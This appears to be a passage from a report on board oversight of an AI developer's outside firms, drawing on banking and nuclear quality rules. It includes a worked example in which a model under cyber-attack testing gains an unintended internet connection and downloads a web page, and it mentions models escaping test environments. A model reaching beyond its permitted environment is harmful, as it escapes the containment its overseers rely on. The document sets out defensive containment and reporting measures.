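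The complaint about checklists is probably fair. A developer that sends the same 200 questions to its caterer and its model tester is unlikely to read either set of answers carefully. But the likelihood test suits banks better than AI developers, because banks can estimate the odds from long experience of supplier failures. Before 2026, a developer would probably have rated a break-in from a supposedly offline test machine as very unlikely, so it might have overseen its testing contractor lightly. The rule on affiliates is reasonable only if someone has confirmed that the subsidiary follows the group's rules. AmerisourceBergen's pharmacy, for example, was outside its parent's reporting system.

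### The nuclear rule

Appendix B to Part 50 of the US federal energy regulations, a binding rule that dates from 1970, lets a company that builds or runs a nuclear plant delegate quality assurance to contractors, but the company "shall retain responsibility" (CustomsMobile, *Appendix B to Part 50*). The parallel rule in eCFR's *§ 72.142 Quality assurance organization* uses the same words.

Appendix B is stricter than the banking guidance about who checks the work. People can't inspect their own work, and quality staff must have enough independence from cost and schedule to put safety first. The plant must have documents showing that a purchased part meets its requirements before anyone installs or uses it. The plant can set "hold points", stages that a contractor may not pass until the plant's representative agrees. After a significant fault, the plant has to find the cause, take steps to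 prevent a repeat, and report the cause and those steps to management.

The quality plan for Fermi 3, a proposed reactor in Michigan, gives inspectors the authority and responsibility to stop work that doesn't follow approved procedures or may endanger safety, according to a Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) document.

An AI developer can't copy all of this, because nobody can specify how a new model will behave the way engineers can specify how strong a pipe must be. The rule is more useful for the test environment, where an inspector can determine whether a machine is offline. The rule requires reports to management but doesn't mention directors, so a board would have to add its own reporting line.

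### How to rank outside companies

A developer could give each outside firm two scores from 1 to 3, one for its access to models and one for the worst harm that could plausibly follow if the firm failed. The harm score should ignore existing safeguards, since those may fail.

| Score | Access | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Can copy or change model weights | Deaths, or damage on a very large scale |
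| 2 | Can use an unreleased model, or a released one with safeguards switched off | A break-in at another company, or a leak of personal data |
| 1 | Can use released models with the usual safeguards, or none at all | Mostly cost and inconvenience to the developer |

The firm's rank is the higher of its access and harm scores, because an average would make some dangerous firms look safe. For example, a supplier that never handles a model but could insert harmful material into its training data might score 1 for access and 3 for harm, which would give it a rank of 3.

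If replacing the firm would take more than six months and its scores are not both 1, its rank goes up by one, to a maximum of 3. Bank regulators have begun to recognise dependence on a hard-to-replace supplier as a risk, according to PYMNTS's *Community Banks’ Biggest Third-Party Risk Is the Vendor They Can’t Replace* (2026).

| Hypothetical firm | Access | Harm | Hard to replace? | Rank | Who decides |
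|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre that stores weights | 3 | 3 | Yes | 3 | The board approves |
| Firm that tests an unreleased model's ability to attack computers | 2 | 3 | Yes | 3 | The board approves |
| Partner that resells a released model running on the developer's servers | 1 | 2 | Yes | 3 | The board approves |
| Data-labelling firm that works with an unreleased model | 2 | 2 | No | 2 | A board committee reviews, then management signs |
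| Payroll software supplier | 1 | 1 | Yes | 1 | Management approves |

The chief risk officer should set the rank, because the executive who wants the contract benefits from a low rank. Before management signs with a firm ranked 2, the committee can send the proposal back or refer it to the full board.

This doesn't have to overwhelm the directors. A developer with 300 outside firms might have eight in the top rank and 30 in the middle. The board would approve each of the eight relationships once a year, including limits on what each firm may do, but wouldn't have to approve every test.

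### When a matter goes back to the directors

Approval at the start isn't enough, since a firm that began by testing released models may later receive an unreleased one. The board could adopt these rules, which go beyond what Delaware law requires:

- If a firm gets more access, changes owner or wants a new subcontractor, the risk officer ranks it again before the change takes effect.
- If an executive has a personal stake in a firm, the committee reviews the relationship whatever its rank.
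- If a firm refuses a required term, whoever approves or reviews firms of that rank decides whether to accept the risk.
- If a model gets outside its permitted environment, or someone steals a model or weights, the committee's chair hears within 24 hours.
- If the incident harms an outsider or the model enters an outsider's systems, or the responsible executive and the risk officer disagree about stopping the work, the full board hears within 24 hours.

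The last rule matters because a disagreement between two executives might otherwise go to the chief executive, who may be keen to launch.

### The rights to secure

For a firm in the top rank, the contract should contain six rights:

- **Inspection.** The developer can visit, read logs and test the machines, so it doesn't have to rely on the firm's account. The banking guidance extends audits to relevant subcontractors and lets a bank send an independent auditor.
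- **Incident notice.** The firm telephones within four hours of suspecting a serious incident and writes within 24. The clock has to start with suspicion, because a firm can spend weeks confirming what happened. The banking guidance recommends agreeing on when and how the firm will give notice, but doesn't set a number of hours.
- **A direct line to the board committee.** The firm's staff can contact the committee's chair without asking the executive who hired them. This helps if that executive ignores or hides a warning.
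- **Power to stop the work.** The firm's engineers and the developer's monitors can each stop a test immediately, so that nobody waits for a manager while a model attacks someone's computer.
- **Limits on subcontracting.** The firm needs consent before it gives work to anyone else, and the subcontractor must accept the same terms. Otherwise the model could end up with a company the developer has never examined.
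- **Termination.** The developer can suspend access at once and end the contract without a penalty. The firm must then return or delete the model, keep the logs and help with any investigation.

Payment terms can undermine these rights. The banking guidance warns against performance measures that reward speed without regard for accuracy. A tester who earns a bonus for finishing early has a reason to ignore a strange connection, so the developer should pay for the booked time even if someone stops the test.

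### Subsidiaries, contractors and minority stakes

These rights weaken as the developer's control over the firm decreases.

| Right | Subsidiary | Contractor | Minority stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Almost any record, through the directors the parent appoints | Only what the contract allows | Usually financial information; safety records only by agreement |
| Incident notice | The parent can impose a deadline through group policy | The contract sets the deadline | None unless the investor negotiated it |
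| Direct line to the committee | The parent can create one | The contract must free staff from confidentiality rules that would prevent it | An observer or director may hear of problems but may not be free to pass them on |
| Power to stop work | The parent can order it | Covers the developer's own project, not the firm's other work | None over the company, but the developer can suspend access to its own models |
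| Limits on subcontracting | Group policy | Covers the developer's own project | At most a veto over certain major contracts |
| Exit | Sale or closure, which may be slow | End the contract | Sell the shares, if someone will buy them |

Even a parent company that can replace a subsidiary's directors has to put its requirements into written policy. An engineer at the subsidiary who finds a fault at midnight needs to know whom to call.

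An investor without control should negotiate terms before it pays. It can ask for a board observer, a yearly security audit by an outside firm, and the right to sell its shares back after a serious breach of safety terms. It can also pay in instalments that depend on the company fixing known weaknesses. Founders may resist, especially if the investor might become a competitor and use what it learns. Limiting the information the investor receives to safety incidents would answer part of that objection.

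When a developer invests in a company that uses its models, the developer's best protection is often a separate agreement covering access to those models. Suppose a developer owns 15% of a start-up that builds a product on its models. The access agreement can require the start-up to report incidents within 24 hours and let the developer switch off the start-up's access, even if the shares carry neither right. Someone other than the executive who manages the investment should decide whether to switch off access.

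### An example: testing an unreleased model

Suppose a developer wants to know how well its next model can attack computers. A research vice-president proposes that an outside firm with 40 employees test the model with some safeguards switched off. The risk officer gives the firm 2 for access and 3 for possible harm, which puts it in the top rank, so the board has to approve the relationship.

Before the vote, the risk officer asks the firm about past faults, including those at other clients, which the firm doesn't have to name. The contract grants the six rights and bans internet access. It also includes the testers' permission for live security monitoring, which the EU's Code requires. The fee is the same whether or not the test is completed.

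The day before the test, an engineer from the risk officer's team tries to reach a public website from every test machine. The engineer also checks that no real organisation uses the name of the fictional target and that an attempt to go online sets off the alarm. These checks are a hold point, so the security team won't issue the access keys until the engineer has signed the results, and the vice-president can't sign instead.

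The first day passes without trouble. At 1 am on the second day, one of the firm's administrators opens a connection to install an update and forgets to close it. The update has disabled the alarm that should sound, and a monitor notices the traffic only at 10 am.

| Deadline | What happens | Who is told |
|---|---|---|
| Day 2, 10:05 am | The monitor stops every run, and the firm disconnects the machines and preserves the logs | The firm's head of testing |
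| Day 2, 2 pm | The firm telephones the developer | The developer's security desk, the risk officer and the vice-president |
| Day 2, 6 pm | The risk officer gives a first account; the firm can also call directly | The chair of the board's safety committee |
| Day 3, 10 am | The firm sends a written report and the logs | The risk officer, who forwards the report to the whole committee |
| Day 3, 6 pm | The firm warns other clients that use the same set-up, without naming the developer | Those clients |
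| Day 9 | The risk officer reports the cause and the repair | The committee |

The logs show that the model had an open connection during nine hours of test runs. In one run it downloaded a public web page, but it didn't enter anyone's systems, so the full board can wait until its next meeting to hear about the fault. If the model had entered a hospital's network, the developer would have to warn the hospital at once and tell the full board within a day of discovering it. The developer might also have to send the EU's AI Office a first report within five days.

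Testing resumes only after the engineer repeats the checks and the committee's chair agrees. The first check was correct when the engineer made it, so repeating it once wouldn't address the cause. The new procedure must also test the connection automatically every few minutes, using a system that the firm's updates can't switch off. Internal auditors later check that it works.

### What a small developer can afford

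A start-up with 25 employees can't send inspectors to every supplier. Some small banks asked regulators for a "safe harbor" because they lacked the resources to examine suppliers thoroughly, according to the Federal Register's *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships* (2023). The regulators answered that the guidance applied to every bank, but that each could fit its checks to its size and risks. In 2026 the Federal Reserve proposed a separate guide for community banks with less than $30 billion in assets, organised around the eight kinds of supplier they use most, according to Mondaq's *Overhauled Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026).

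A small AI developer could begin with the few firms that handle its unreleased models or weights. One director could read their incident reports, and an engineer outside the team buying a test could check the testing firm's connection to the developer's systems in an afternoon. For suppliers that pose less risk, existing audit certificates and a standard contract may be enough. Several small developers could also share the cost of examining a supplier, with advice on competition law.

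Reducing a supplier's access may take less work than monitoring the supplier. If a testing firm connects to a model on the developer's own isolated servers, the developer controls the internet connection and keeps the logs. The developer still needs the right to be told of incidents and to stop the test, but it has much less to inspect at the firm.

### What a dominant supplier will refuse

A large cloud provider is unlikely to let one customer inspect its data centres, approve all its subcontractors or phone its engineers. It may instead offer an independent auditor's report and a standard promise to report breaches "without undue delay". A developer that needs the computing power next month has little choice but to accept these terms.

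Small banks have a similar problem with the companies that run their main computer systems. According to The Paypers' *The Federal Reserve, FDIC, OCC clarify bank core provider oversight*, a few large suppliers hold much of that market, and banks have struggled to get information from them or negotiate terms. Some contracts don't specify the fee for moving to a competitor, which makes it hard to leave. In a 2025 request for information, the OCC also included cloud services and AI among the essential services banks buy, and expressed concern about consolidation among such suppliers.

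The 2023 guidance suggests negotiating as a group, using another supplier or doing the work in-house. A developer can also encrypt its weights, keep the keys itself and store a copy with a second provider. Encryption helps less while the model is running, because the computer usually has to decrypt the weights to use them. The second copy makes it easier to leave the first provider but gives thieves another place to steal the weights from.

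The proposed guidance allows for some remaining risk, including where a bank lacks bargaining power, according to the National Law Review's *Proposed Interagency Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). But under the guidance, if a supplier withholds information the bank reasonably needs, other sources may not be enough to make the relationship acceptable. Bank regulators may also take action against suppliers. AI developers can't count on similar help, since most AI safety laws regulate the developer and not its suppliers.

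The board should see a list of the terms that a top-ranked supplier refused, along with what the developer will do instead and how long it would take to leave that supplier. Directors might reasonably accept an auditor's report instead of a data centre visit, but they should be much less willing to store model weights with a provider that won't promise to report a theft by a fixed deadline.
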